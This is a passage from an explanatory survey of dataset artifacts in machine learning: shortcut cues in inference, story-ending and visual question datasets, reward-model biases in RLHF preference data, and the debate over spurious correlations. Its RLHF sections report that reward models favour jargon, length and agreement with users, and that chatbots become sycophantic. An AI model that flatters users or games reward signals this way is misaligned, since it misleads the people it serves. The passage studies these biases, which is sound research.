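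Right endings used more pronouns and adjectives, and more often contained "and". Wrong endings more often started with a name, as in the example about John, and used more negative words such as "hates". Right endings were only slightly longer, averaging 8.75 words compared with 8.47 for wrong ones. Schwartz and colleagues note that people who write deceptive text also tend to use fewer pronouns and more negative words. They suggest that writing something incoherent puts people in a different state of mind, but they did not test this.

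On the actual task, in which exactly one of two endings is right, the classifier's accuracy rose to 72.4%. A simple calculation shows why a comparison is easier. Suppose that the classifier's scores for right and wrong endings have normal distributions with the same spread, and that their averages are d standard deviations apart. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then:

accuracy on single endings = Φ(d/2)

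accuracy on pairs of independent endings = Φ(d/√2)

An accuracy of 64.5% on single endings implies that d is about 0.74, which predicts about 70% accuracy on pairs. The actual accuracy on pairs may be slightly higher because the same person wrote both endings, so comparing them cancels out some of that person's habits. If so, using one writer per pair, a precaution against differences between writers, made the remaining pattern easier to use.

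A neural language model that used the stories themselves scored 67.7%, less than the classifier that used only the style of the endings. Combining the two gave 75.2%, the best published result at the time. Someone who saw only that score could easily have taken it for progress in understanding stories.

Correct endings also differed in style depending on whether people wrote them for their own stories or for someone else's. Those written for people's own stories averaged 11 words, and the classifier could tell the two kinds apart 68.5% of the time. The official training data contains only complete stories by single authors, so its endings differ in style from both endings in the test.

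Clearer instructions may reduce these patterns. For COPA, another test of common sense, the writers had to keep both alternatives as brief as possible and avoid names and slang. The style classifier scored only 53.2% on it, although Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that COPA's small size of 1,000 examples may partly explain the low score.

### Questions about a picture the asker can see

In visual question answering, a model answers a question about an image. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) introduced the best-known dataset for this task, also called VQA, with about 250,000 images and 760,000 questions. Crowdworkers wrote the questions while looking at the images, which affected what they asked.

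People rarely ask whether there is a clock tower in a picture unless they can see one. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that the answer to questions beginning "Is there a clock" was "yes" 98% of the time. Always answering "yes" to questions beginning "Do you see a" scored 87%. Other patterns come more from the choice of photographs. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", presumably because the collection contained many pictures of tennis, and "2" was right for 39% of questions beginning "How many".

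A model given only the questions scored 48.2%, and always answering "yes" scored 27.4%. MCB, which won a 2016 competition, scored 60.4% using both the questions and the images.

The entropy of the answer given the question, H(A | Q), measures how uncertain the answer remains for someone who has read only the question. Making each answer equally common across the dataset doesn't ensure that this entropy is high, because "yes" and "no" could each account for half of all answers while the answer to "Is there a clock" was still nearly always "yes". Goyal and colleagues tried to raise H(A | Q) by giving each question a second image with a different answer. They showed workers a question, its answer and 24 images similar to the original, and asked them to pick one where the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new image.

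The resulting dataset, VQA v2, has about twice as many image-question pairs as the original. The average entropy of the answers to each type of question rose by 56%. But workers could not find a suitable image for 22% of the questions, for instance because none of the pictures showed a banana that wasn't yellow. For about 9% of questions, the new answer was the same as the old one.

Models trained on the original data did worse on the balanced set. MCB fell from 60.4% to 54.2%, and the question-only model from 48.2% to 41.4%. Retraining on the full balanced data brought MCB back to 59.1%, but the question-only model reached only 43.0%. That is still high for a model that gets no image input, because it can be right on one image in each pair, though not both.

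Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, rearranged the same data into a harder test. They grouped questions that had the same opening words and the same answer, and put each group into either the training set or the test set. Common answers in training therefore became rare in the test. For "What sport" questions, for example, the most common answer was "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. They also tried to make sure that the training set contained nearly every word needed in the test. The resulting datasets are called VQA-CP, for "changing priors".

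| Model | VQA v1 | VQA-CP v1 | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for each type of question | 35.1% | 8.4% | 32.1% | 8.8% |
| Question only | 48.2% | 20.2% | 43.0% | 16.0% |
| SAN (question and image) | 55.9% | 26.9% | 52.0% | 25.0% |
| MCB (question and image) | 61.0% | 34.4% | 59.7% | 36.3% |

On yes-or-no questions, MCB's accuracy fell from 81.6% on VQA v1 to 38.0% on VQA-CP v1. This is worse than random guessing, because the pattern the model had learned now led it to wrong answers. VQA-CP is therefore good for detecting reliance on such patterns, but it exaggerates the harm they do in ordinary use. Most bananas are yellow, for example, so a person can reasonably use that fact to interpret a blurry picture of one.

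### Questions made from templates

The VQA and VQA-CP results come from models of 2015 to 2017. Later models that handle both text and images encode far more knowledge about the world, so a correct answer given without the image is harder to interpret. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose a way to separate a model's prior knowledge from what it can learn from a test's accidental patterns.

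One test of image questions divides them into five parts, trains a language model (Qwen2-7B) on the text and answers of four parts, and measures how well it answers the fifth without images. After five rounds, every question has a score from a model that did not train on it. The model also answers the questions before this training, and the difference between the two scores shows how much the other questions reveal about the answers.

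| Test | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (spatial questions about video) | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench (visual skills such as judging depth) | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar (questions selected to need the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME (questions about video) | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU (questions that need expert knowledge) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

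The two largest gains are on tests whose questions come mostly from templates. For most kinds of question in VSI-Bench, a program takes measurements from scanned rooms and inserts them into fixed sentences. The patterns are just as strong in these tests, even though no worker was trying to think of an easy question. More than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which object is closer, books were the right answer in 60 of 64 cases and a bookcase in none of 42. These are collection artifacts because they depend on which rooms and objects the designers included.

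The results for MMMU are different. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, yet training Qwen2-7B on some of the questions hardly improved its answers to the rest. Brown and colleagues conclude that success without images on MMMU mostly reflects existing knowledge. Testing a model without training it can also miss the problem. Qwen2-7B started at about 25% on both MMStar and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, but training raised its score by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench.

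The patterns can also affect models that never train on the test. The researchers trained LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 other questions made from VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with video and by 18.8 points without it. Much of the apparent improvement in spatial reasoning could therefore have come from learning typical answers.

They then used hand-written rules to remove 54% of VSI-Bench's questions. The trained model's score without video fell from 44.7 to 32.0, while its score with video fell from 57.1 to 48.7. The gap widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points, but it did not change when they removed the same number of questions at random. However, the smaller test has a different mix of questions, and the researchers did not repeat their diagnosis on it.

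A small gain, like a low hypothesis-only score, does not prove that a test is clean. Splitting related questions across different parts can also inflate the gain. This mattered little for VSI-Bench, where the gain was still 17.0 points when all questions about a room stayed in the same part. On CV-Bench, the gain ranged from 13 to 18 points across repeated runs.

### Choosing the better of two answers

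Chatbot developers also collect preference data by showing a person two answers to the same request and asking which is better. They use these choices to train a reward model, whose scores are meant to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The rater usually writes nothing, so any pattern comes from how people choose and which answers they compare. Reward models usually assume that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores r:

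P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

This formula doesn't distinguish good reasons for a choice from bad ones. Suppose raters pick an answer with a bulleted list over one without a list 65.5% of the time, and all other differences between the answers average out. The reward model fits these choices best if it adds ln(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64, to the score of any answer with a list. It would learn the same bonus whether the lists were clearer or the raters were just skimming.

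The 65.5% figure comes from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), which examined 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, a preference dataset that developers often use to train reward models. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time.

To find out what reward models learn from such data, they had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. The five features were length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. They collected 100 pairs for each feature and had three people judge each pair. They then compared the majority choice with the scores of four reward models trained on Skywork.

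The reward models scored the version with a list higher in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version higher in 60.1%. People chose the version with a list about as often as the models. For jargon and vagueness, however, the models' choice differed from the human majority's more than half the time. Averaged over all five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with the human choice and +0.36 with the models' choice.

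Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that training can turn a slight imbalance in the data into a strong preference. Their results fit this, but a 54.4% share for jargon is a weak imbalance, and the models may have learned to reward technical wording from other sources. Each comparison with people also uses only 100 pairs of short English exchanges.

There is similar evidence for answer length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews studies in which chosen answers tended to be longer, and in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight tendency toward longer answers.

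### Agreement with the user

Raters may be one cause of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users too readily. An earlier analysis, summarised in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found statistically significant sycophancy in all five reward models it tested, although four newer models did much better than an older one. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), reward models were slightly more likely to score agreement above correction when the user had pressured the chatbot, for example by asking "Are you sure?"

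But agreeing with someone who is right is not sycophantic. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore took into account whether the user's claim was valid. They studied 41,783 examples from three preference datasets:

- **HH-RLHF**, in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves
- **Chatbot Arena**, in which users of a public website voted on answers to their own requests
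- **Community Alignment**, in which annotators in five countries compared four answers at a time

The language model Gemini 3 Flash Preview labelled the validity of each claim and rated how far each answer agreed with the user, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit agreement. This method matched the majority judgment of three researchers on 92% of the 299 examples checked. The table shows how often the preferred answer was more or less agreeable than the other one. The "difference" is the first figure minus the third.

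| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Difference, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Difference, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Difference, contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
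| Difference, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52% in Community Alignment. The overall preference for agreement is modest, and much of it is appropriate. The Chatbot Arena result for invalid moral claims is more worrying, because users there favoured agreement most strongly where it was least justified. Some of these categories may contain little more than 100 comparisons, so differences of two or three points are not informative.

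Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the collection method may explain some of the variation. Someone voting on an answer to their own question may choose what they like, while Community Alignment's setup may have encouraged annotators to think more about values. The datasets also contain different requests and answers, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the raters' role.

### When a preference is legitimate

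In natural language inference, the word "sleeping" has no general connection with contradiction, so a model that relies on it is clearly using a shortcut. Preference data is less clear-cut because the label is a matter of opinion. If people find lists easier to read, a reward model that scores lists higher has learned a real preference. But it is using a shortcut if it also scores a list higher where prose would be better, or scores a padded answer above a short one with the same content.

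One way to tell these cases apart is to change only the feature. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten pairs, people still preferred lists when the content was roughly the same, which suggests that they valued the format itself. They did not share the reward models' preference for jargon. This test does not show whether people are right to prefer something. A reader may really like a confident answer that agrees with a false belief, and a developer who wants accurate answers would have good reason to overrule that preference.

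Preference ratings can also mislead a model when the raters are right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if most users in a dataset make valid claims, raters will be right to reward agreement, but a model may learn to agree in general. To learn to agree only with valid claims, it would need enough examples of people rejecting agreement with false ones.

Removing the feature's influence altogether also has drawbacks. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment that tried two ways of weakening the link between length and reward. Both made the reward model less accurate at predicting preferences overall. The model's failure rate more than doubled on requests where annotators favoured the longer answer.

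## How a small bias becomes a measurable correlation, and when it is a fault

Raters' preference for bulleted lists and SNLI writers' frequent use of the word "sleeping" both produce correlations in the data, but only the second is plainly an accident of how people worked. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) looked for a general way to make such judgments. They modelled how a small bias in collection produces a correlation between a word and a label, and derived a statistical test from the model. They also argued that every correlation of this kind is a fault in any task meant to test language understanding. Other dataset builders have adopted the test, but researchers objected to the argument within a year.

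### Tasks in which no single word helps

Gardner and colleagues call a task a competency problem if no single feature carries any information about the label. With two labels, 0 and 1, this means:

P(label 1 | feature i is present) = 0.5 for every feature i

With three labels, as in SNLI, each label would have a probability of one third, and the answer could come only from combinations of features. A hallway lamp with a switch at each end works the same way. Flipping either switch always turns the lamp on or off, but someone who can see only one switch cannot tell whether the lamp is on.

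Gardner and colleagues use the sorting of film reviews into positive and negative as their main example. "Amazing" appears mostly in positive reviews, so a program can do well by looking for it. But the word also occurs in sarcastic remarks and after "not", and a competent reader takes the rest of the sentence into account. They argue that the correlation reflects how often reviewers use the word in praise, and that a program's success with it is no evidence of understanding. In a good test of understanding, every word, including "amazing", would therefore appear equally often in positive and negative reviews.

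### From a habit to a correlation

Gardner and colleagues model how real data departs from this ideal with a person who draws reviews at random from a collection that meets the condition. If a review is negative and contains "amazing", the person discards it with probability r and draws again. The person keeps all other reviews. Gardner and colleagues use this procedure because its outcome resembles that of many real biases, and they do not claim that anyone builds a dataset this way. If writers rarely think of "amazing" when they write something negative, the result is much the same as if someone had removed most of the negative reviews that contain the word.

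Let f be the share of reviews in the ideal collection that contain the word. Half of these are positive and half negative. The person ends up with a positive review containing "amazing" either by drawing one straight away, or by drawing a negative one, discarding it and getting a positive one later. The probability a of this outcome is therefore:

a = f/2 + (f r/2) a, which gives a = f / (2 − f r)

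The probability b of ending up with any review that contains the word also includes the negative ones the person keeps:

b = f/2 + (f/2)(1 − r) + (f r/2) b, which gives b = f (2 − r) / (2 − f r)

Dividing a by b gives the share of positive reviews among those with the word:

P(positive | "amazing") = 1 / (2 − r)

The frequency f cancels out, so the result is the same for rare and common words. For example, suppose the person draws 100 positive and 100 negative reviews containing "amazing", and r is 0.5. The person discards about 50 of the negative ones, so 100 of the remaining 150 are positive, or 66.7%. With r = 0 the share stays at 50%, and as r approaches 1 it approaches 100%.

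### Telling a bias from chance

A dataset contains only a limited number n of examples with the word, so the observed share p̂ will differ somewhat from the expected share p. For independent examples, the variance of p̂ is:

p (1 − p) / n = (1 − r) / ((2 − r)² n)

(The published paper squares the fraction (1 − r)/(2 − r)² once more, which is a mistake. For unbiased data, it would make the standard deviation half as large as it really is. The test below does not use that formula, so its results are unaffected.)

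The test compares the observed share with p₀, the share expected without any bias:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀ (1 − p₀) / n)

The result is the number of standard deviations by which the word's share of label 1 exceeds the expected share. The test is one-sided because discarding examples with label 0 can only raise the share of label 1.

For a single word, a z of 2.33 would be significant at the 1% level. But Gardner and colleagues tested all 28,000 words in SNLI's vocabulary, so about 280 would pass that threshold by chance even in unbiased data. They therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 1% by the number of tests. This raises the threshold to a z of about 4.96 and keeps the chance of any false positive across the vocabulary to about 1%.

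Putting the expected share 1/(2 − r) into the test shows how often a word must occur before its expected z reaches the threshold z*. In a task with two equally common labels, the number is:

n = (z* (2 − r) / r)²

| Probability r of discarding | Expected share of label 1 | Occurrences needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90.9% | about 40 |
| 0.5 | 66.7% | about 220 |
| 0.2 | 55.6% | about 2,000 |
| 0.1 | 52.6% | about 8,900 |
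| 0.02 | 50.5% | about 240,000 |

At these counts, a word passes the test about half the time, because its observed share is as likely to fall below the expected share as above it. The test can therefore detect a strong bias in a fairly rare word. But if someone discards just one in fifty of the unwanted examples, the test would detect the bias only in the most common words of a very large corpus.

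### Why more data does not help

Collecting more examples in the same way reduces the random variation in p̂ but leaves its expected value at 1/(2 − r). The expected z, √n × r/(2 − r), therefore grows with n while the bias stays the same. With r = 0.1, a word that occurs 2,000 times has an expected z of 2.4 and would usually go unnoticed, while one that occurs 32,000 times has an expected z of 9.4. The expected share of examples with label 1 is 52.6% in both cases.

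Gardner and colleagues write that realistic datasets deviate more and more from competency problems as they grow. A test does detect more deviations in a larger dataset, but the deviations are no bigger. In SNLI, they found far fewer significant words in a random 24% of the training data than in the full set. Keeping 24% of the data roughly halves every word's z-score, so most words that scored between 5 and 10 drop below the threshold, even though the smaller sample is no less biased.

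For the same reason, the number of significant words is a poor way to compare datasets of different sizes. *CKBP v2* (2023), a dataset for judging statements of common-sense knowledge, reports 83 artifacts among 3,852 vocabulary items, excluding words that occur fewer than 20 times. The paper calls this relatively few, but a larger dataset collected in the same way would probably have more. *Jamp* (2023), a Japanese inference dataset about time, makes better use of the test. A program generates its examples from templates, so its builders could run the test during generation and change words and templates that gave away the label. The only notable artifact left was the name "Vita", which was just above the threshold.

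The formula also assumes that occurrences are independent. When an SNLI worker reused a sentence for many captions, the formula counts each copy as new evidence, although the worker made only one choice. A word in that sentence can therefore reach significance too easily. This matters little for a word with a z of 40, but it is a reason for caution with words just above the threshold.

### What the test adds for SNLI

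Many of the words Gardner and colleagues point to in SNLI are familiar from earlier work, such as "nobody" for contradiction, "outdoors" for entailment and "vacation" for neutral. But they found many more significant words than a ranking by PMI would suggest. Since SNLI's labels are equally common, PMI ranks words only by the share of their occurrences that have a given label. The z-score also accounts for how much evidence there is for that share.

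Applying the test to the earlier counts for contradiction shows the difference. The last row is an invented example, and the threshold is again 4.96.

| Word | Occurrences | In contradictions | PMI | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A word used three times | 3 | 100% | 1.10 | 2.4 |
| cats | 199 | 89% | 0.98 | 16.7 |
| sleeping | 1,747 | 84% | 0.92 | 44.9 |
| A very common word | 100,000 | 40% | 0.18 | 44.7 |

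The word used three times has the highest PMI but fails the test, so add-100 smoothing isn't needed to exclude it. The very common word would rank near the bottom by PMI, but the evidence that it is associated with contradiction is as strong as for "sleeping".

In SNLI, "for" and "to" have the highest z for neutral, and "there" has the highest z for entailment, with "near" in fifth place. These words are very frequent and lean only slightly towards one label. "To" and "for" often introduce the purposes that workers are known to have added to neutral hypotheses. "There" is not a strong sign of entailment in the human-written hypotheses, but it begins the instructions' example of an entailment, and its high z suggests that workers may have copied it from the example.

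A correlation can be statistically certain and still too weak to affect a model. To test whether models learn these correlations, Gardner and colleagues gave trained models single-word inputs, with the word as either the premise or the hypothesis and the other sentence left empty. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest, among words that occurred at least 20 times. ALBERT, a compact variant of BERT, trained on SNLI, gave the label a higher average probability for the high-z words than for the low-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. The difference for entailment was only 2.2 points in a RoBERTa model trained on RTE, an older dataset about a hundredth the size of SNLI.

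This shows that the models had learned associations between single words and labels, but it is weaker evidence that they had done so for words like "for". The high-z groups probably included words that strongly predict a label, such as "sleeping", which could account for much of the difference. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that one-word inputs are very unnatural and may not show how a model treats the same words in a sentence.

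Gardner and colleagues also applied the test to a grammatical task in which a significant result is sometimes harmless. The task is to decide whether a prepositional phrase belongs to the verb, as in "We ate spaghetti with forks", or to the noun, as in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs". The features are verb-preposition pairs. When the pair is "have" and "of", the phrase almost always belongs to the noun, because English allows "of" to attach to "have" only in archaic or unusual constructions. They say in a footnote that such pairs are not artifacts. The test can therefore show that a correlation exists, but deciding whether it is a fault takes some knowledge of the task.

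### Is "amazing" a fault?

Before *Competency Problems*, researchers often divided correlations into genuine and spurious ones, with "spurious" roughly meaning that a model should not rely on them. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, call a word genuine if, other things being equal, one would expect it to help determine the label. In film reviews, "wonderful" is genuine, while "Spielberg" is spurious, since the director's name goes with praise only because many of his films are well liked. A simple classifier doesn't make this distinction, and theirs treated "seagal", the surname of an actor known for martial-arts films, as a stronger sign of a negative review than "failure".

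To separate the two kinds automatically, Wang and Culotta searched for similar sentences that differed in the word of interest. "It's refreshing to see a movie that" came from a positive review, and its closest match, which had "rare" instead of "refreshing", came from a negative one. This suggests that "refreshing" matters. A phrase about the direction of "spielberg" matched one about the direction of "kevin", but both were positive, so the match gave no similar evidence for "spielberg". People found the distinction easy. "Amazing" is clearly genuine by this standard, for example, and two annotators agreed on about 96% of the words they labelled.

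Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is a sign of a good review and that a system for classifying real reviews should use it. Their objection applies when the goal is to build or test a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment. Evidence from real reviews gives them some support. *On Positivity Bias in Negative Reviews* (2021) found that negative reviews contained more positive words than negative words in nearly all the datasets it examined, partly because they more often put a negation before a positive word. A reader who only counted positive words would often misjudge negative reviews. But positive reviews contained even more positive words, so the words still carried information about the label.

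### Correlation and relevance come apart

In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) examined the argument with an artificial language so small that every probability is known. Each sentence names a food, uses a verb such as "was" or "wasn't", and ends with an adjective, as in "The pizza was delicious". The sentiment depends only on the verb and the adjective.

Suppose the writers like pizza and dislike sushi. Eisenstein represents this with a number α between −1 and 1, where 0 means no preference. The share of sentences about pizza that are positive is then (1 + α)/2, or 80% if α is 0.6. The food is therefore correlated with the label, but replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes the sentiment of a sentence. A model that relied on this correlation would fail with writers who prefer sushi.

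A word can also affect the label without being correlated with it. Suppose writers express approval with "was delicious" or "wasn't disappointing", and disapproval with "was disappointing" or "wasn't delicious". If all four phrases are equally common, each verb and each adjective occurs equally often in positive and negative sentences. A test for correlations between single words and labels would therefore find nothing, even though changing any one of these words reverses the label.

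This balance is very fragile. The table shows what happens when writers use negation more or less often, assuming equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. "Delicious" stands for any positive adjective.

| Positive sentences without negation | Negative sentences without negation | Share positive with "delicious" | Share positive with "wasn't" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
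| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the first row, as in ordinary writing, people mostly say what they mean without negation, so "delicious" is a strong sign of approval. In the second row, critics nearly always write "wasn't delicious", which makes the adjective uninformative but makes "wasn't" a strong sign of disapproval. Only the last row meets the condition for every word, and there half of all praise takes the form "wasn't disappointing". Eisenstein points out that a larger grammar would need even more such coincidences. The deviations in this example arise from ordinary use of language, whereas Gardner and colleagues attribute deviations mainly to bias in how people create data.

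Eisenstein concludes that correlations deserve attention mainly when the label does not depend on the feature. In film reviews, the label depends on words like "amazing" but not on the names of the actors. He expects correlations with such names to be less reliable too, because tastes and frequencies vary more between groups of writers than word meanings do. Reviewers who dislike pizza are easier to imagine than reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult. Finding the irrelevant features takes knowledge of the task, since correlations alone cannot reveal them.

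Eisenstein's approach also has a gap. Many researchers became interested in artifacts because negation words predicted contradiction in natural language inference. In the toy language, though, "wasn't" affects the sentiment just as much as the adjective. He acknowledges that neither the absence of correlation nor causal relevance gives a reason to treat negation differently from adjectives.

### Features that a reader needs but cannot rely on alone

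Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, address this problem by asking about each feature's effect in more detail. They use two quantities from the study of causes:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that an example's label would change if something else replaced the feature.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question.

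A director's name scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, so it is irrelevant. In one example of negation, the premise is "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis is "The differential will not grow". The word "not" is necessary here, because a reader could not tell that the hypothesis contradicts the premise if the word were hidden. It is not sufficient, because adding "not" to a sentence produces a contradiction only with certain premises. "Amazing" also seems to be necessary but not sufficient. Replacing it in "The film was amazing" would often change the sentiment, but adding it to a bad review might only make the review sarcastic.

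Joshi and colleagues therefore argue that relying on a single word is not always a fault. A model should react to "not", but it is at fault if it ignores everything else. Negation correlates with contradiction in inference datasets partly because it affects what follows from a sentence, and partly because workers used it too readily to write contradictions. A high z for "nobody" reflects both causes and does not show how much each contributes.

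An experiment on two features of MultiNLI supported the distinction. The first feature, two exclamation marks that the researchers added to the end of some hypotheses, was irrelevant by design. The second was word overlap between premise and hypothesis, which often matters for entailment. The researchers trained RoBERTa on data in which the feature and the label were unrelated, then gradually erased the feature from the model's internal representation of each example. Erasing the exclamation marks hardly affected accuracy on the inference task, while erasing word overlap reduced it considerably. The two features also differ in other ways, since punctuation at the end of a sentence is much easier to isolate than a relation between two sentences. Still, the result shows that removing a feature that correlates with the label can damage a model.

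Necessary features also make models harder to test. A tester can replace a director's name and check that the answer stays the same. But changing "not" or the word overlap often should change the answer, so the tester needs examples that share the feature but have different labels. Such examples usually differ in other ways too. Joshi and colleagues compared two sets of pairs in which the hypothesis took most or all of its words from the premise but did not follow from it. A RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI got 93.6% of the pairs from MultiNLI right, but only 56.2% of those from HANS, a test set built to expose reliance on word overlap. The HANS pairs require more grammar, such as understanding the passive, so part of the low score may have nothing to do with overlap.

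The definitions are not easy to apply, because measuring either probability means changing many examples and having someone label the results. Joshi and colleagues define any feature that is not fully sufficient as spurious to some degree, then concede that this may cover all features in language, because context can modify the effect of almost anything. Their position is close to that of Gardner and colleagues, except that they do not think a model should ignore every such feature.

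### What the data is for

*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) accepts that "amazing" can mislead a model but still favors models learning what the word usually means. People often have to interpret a text without knowing its full context, and they fall back on what is usually true. A model that had learned nothing from the typical use of "amazing" could not do this.

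They also give an example of the harm such habits can do. A RoBERTa model trained to classify film reviews was given the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought." The writer could be pleased or disappointed, but the model classified it as positive with 99.99% confidence. Three methods for estimating each word's influence all put "great" or "surprise" among the three most influential words. The example covers one sentence and a model from 2019, so it does not show how often the problem occurs.

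Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, take a similar position but make it numerical. They argue that a feature's influence on a model should equal its real effect on the label, whether or not that effect is zero. Their example is a rating such as "8/10" in the text of a review. It can mislead a model when the rest of the review is scathing, but it helps when the rest is ambiguous. They estimate the effect as the average change in the label when the feature is added and everything else stays the same:

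effect = average of [ label with the feature − label without it ]

One average would still be a crude guide for "amazing". The word makes a plain sentence more positive but a sentence with "not" more negative, and a model has to learn both effects.

These positions differ partly because researchers have different aims. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviewed 287 papers to find out why researchers considered a correlation spurious. The most common reason, in 44% of the papers, was that it would not hold in new data. Others were that it was irrelevant to the task (36%), that it could cause harm (28%), or that a human would not use it (18%). Only 4% relied on a causal definition. Some papers gave more than one reason. These judgments can conflict. For example, a correlation between a group's name and toxicity might hold in new data from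 the same website and still be harmful in a moderation system.

Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and more often depends on what the developer or user intends. This seems right for "amazing". The z-test can establish from the dataset whether the share of positive reviews among those with the word differs from 50%, but whether it should be 50% depends on how someone wants to use the dataset.

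### What a dataset builder would do

Suppose that a builder has collected 1,000 film reviews containing "amazing", of which 900 are positive. The sides in this dispute would give different advice:

| Position | What to do about "amazing" | What else to do |
|---|---|---|
| Gardner and colleagues | Reach equal numbers, for example by adding 800 negative reviews that contain the word | Do the same for every other word that fails the test |
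| Eisenstein | Leave the correlation | Look for features that should not affect sentiment, such as actors' names, and break their link with the label |
| Joshi and colleagues | Keep the word as evidence | Add examples of rare combinations, such as double negation |
| Schwartz and Stanovsky | Keep its usual meaning | Add negation, sarcasm and metaphor, and allow "cannot tell" as an answer |

These researchers agree more on practice than on theory. Most would welcome more negative reviews that say "not amazing", and all would want to break the link between "Spielberg" and praise. They disagree mainly about when to stop. Gardner and colleagues want every word to appear equally often with each label, and would approach this partly by editing existing examples so that the label changes about half the time. The others see no reason to continue once a model has enough examples to learn how "not"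 changes the meaning of "amazing". Schwartz and Stanovsky add that even if every word were balanced, some pairs of words would still predict the label, and that balancing every combination of words would leave nothing to learn.

The case for equal shares is stronger for a test set than for training data. If "amazing" occurs equally often in positive and negative reviews, a program that only looks for the word scores 50% on those reviews, so a high score must come from something else. The symmetric version of FEVER applies the same idea to two-word phrases. A balanced test set does not estimate how well a program would do on ordinary reviews, where "amazing" is informative, so a developer who wants that estimate also needs a random sample.

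The argument is weaker for training, where Gardner and colleagues say only that balanced data is "presumably" needed. A model can use the usual meaning of "amazing" correctly if it also learns when that meaning does not apply. By contrast, breaking the link between words like "sleeping" and the label in SNLI removes nothing a model needs to know.

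## How artifacts produce a skewed, long-tailed set of features

A very large number of SNLI's words are associated with some label by the z-test. The frequent ones are more useful to a model in training, because a word that occurs in thousands of examples can improve many more predictions than one that occurs in a dozen. Du and colleagues argue that artifacts concentrate much of the information about the labels in a small group of frequent words. They rank words by local mutual information (LMI), which Schuster and colleagues had used to rank phrases in FEVER.

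### Frequency and association in one score

LMI multiplies the PMI of a word w and a label y by the probability that they occur together:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log [ p(y | w) / p(y) ]

All three probabilities come from counting word occurrences. To get p(w, y), one counts how often w occurs in examples with label y and divides by the number of occurrences of all words in the dataset. (Du and colleagues describe the total in p(w, y) as the number of unique words, which would not give a true probability. Dividing every score by the same wrong number would not change the ranking, however.)

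Suppose that a dataset contains one million word occurrences, divided equally among three labels:

| Word | Occurrences | In contradictions | PMI | LMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 10,000 | 6,000 | 0.59 | 0.0035 |
| nobody | 200 | 200 | 1.10 | 0.0002 |

PMI ranks "nobody" first because it never occurs under another label, while LMI ranks "not" first, with a score 16 times that of "nobody". The order reverses in real data too. In the part of SNLI that Proebsting and Poliak examined, "Nobody" occurs 592 times, 93% of them in contradictions, which gives it a higher PMI than "sleeping". But "sleeping" is about three times as common, and its LMI is 2.4 times as high.

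A phrase can also have a high LMI mostly because it is frequent. In FEVER's training set, "to be" ranks above "unable to" by LMI for refuted claims, although only 50% of the occurrences of "to be" are in refuted claims, compared with 88% for "unable to". Based on Schuster and colleagues' scores, "to be" occurs more than three times as often as "unable to".

### What training rewards

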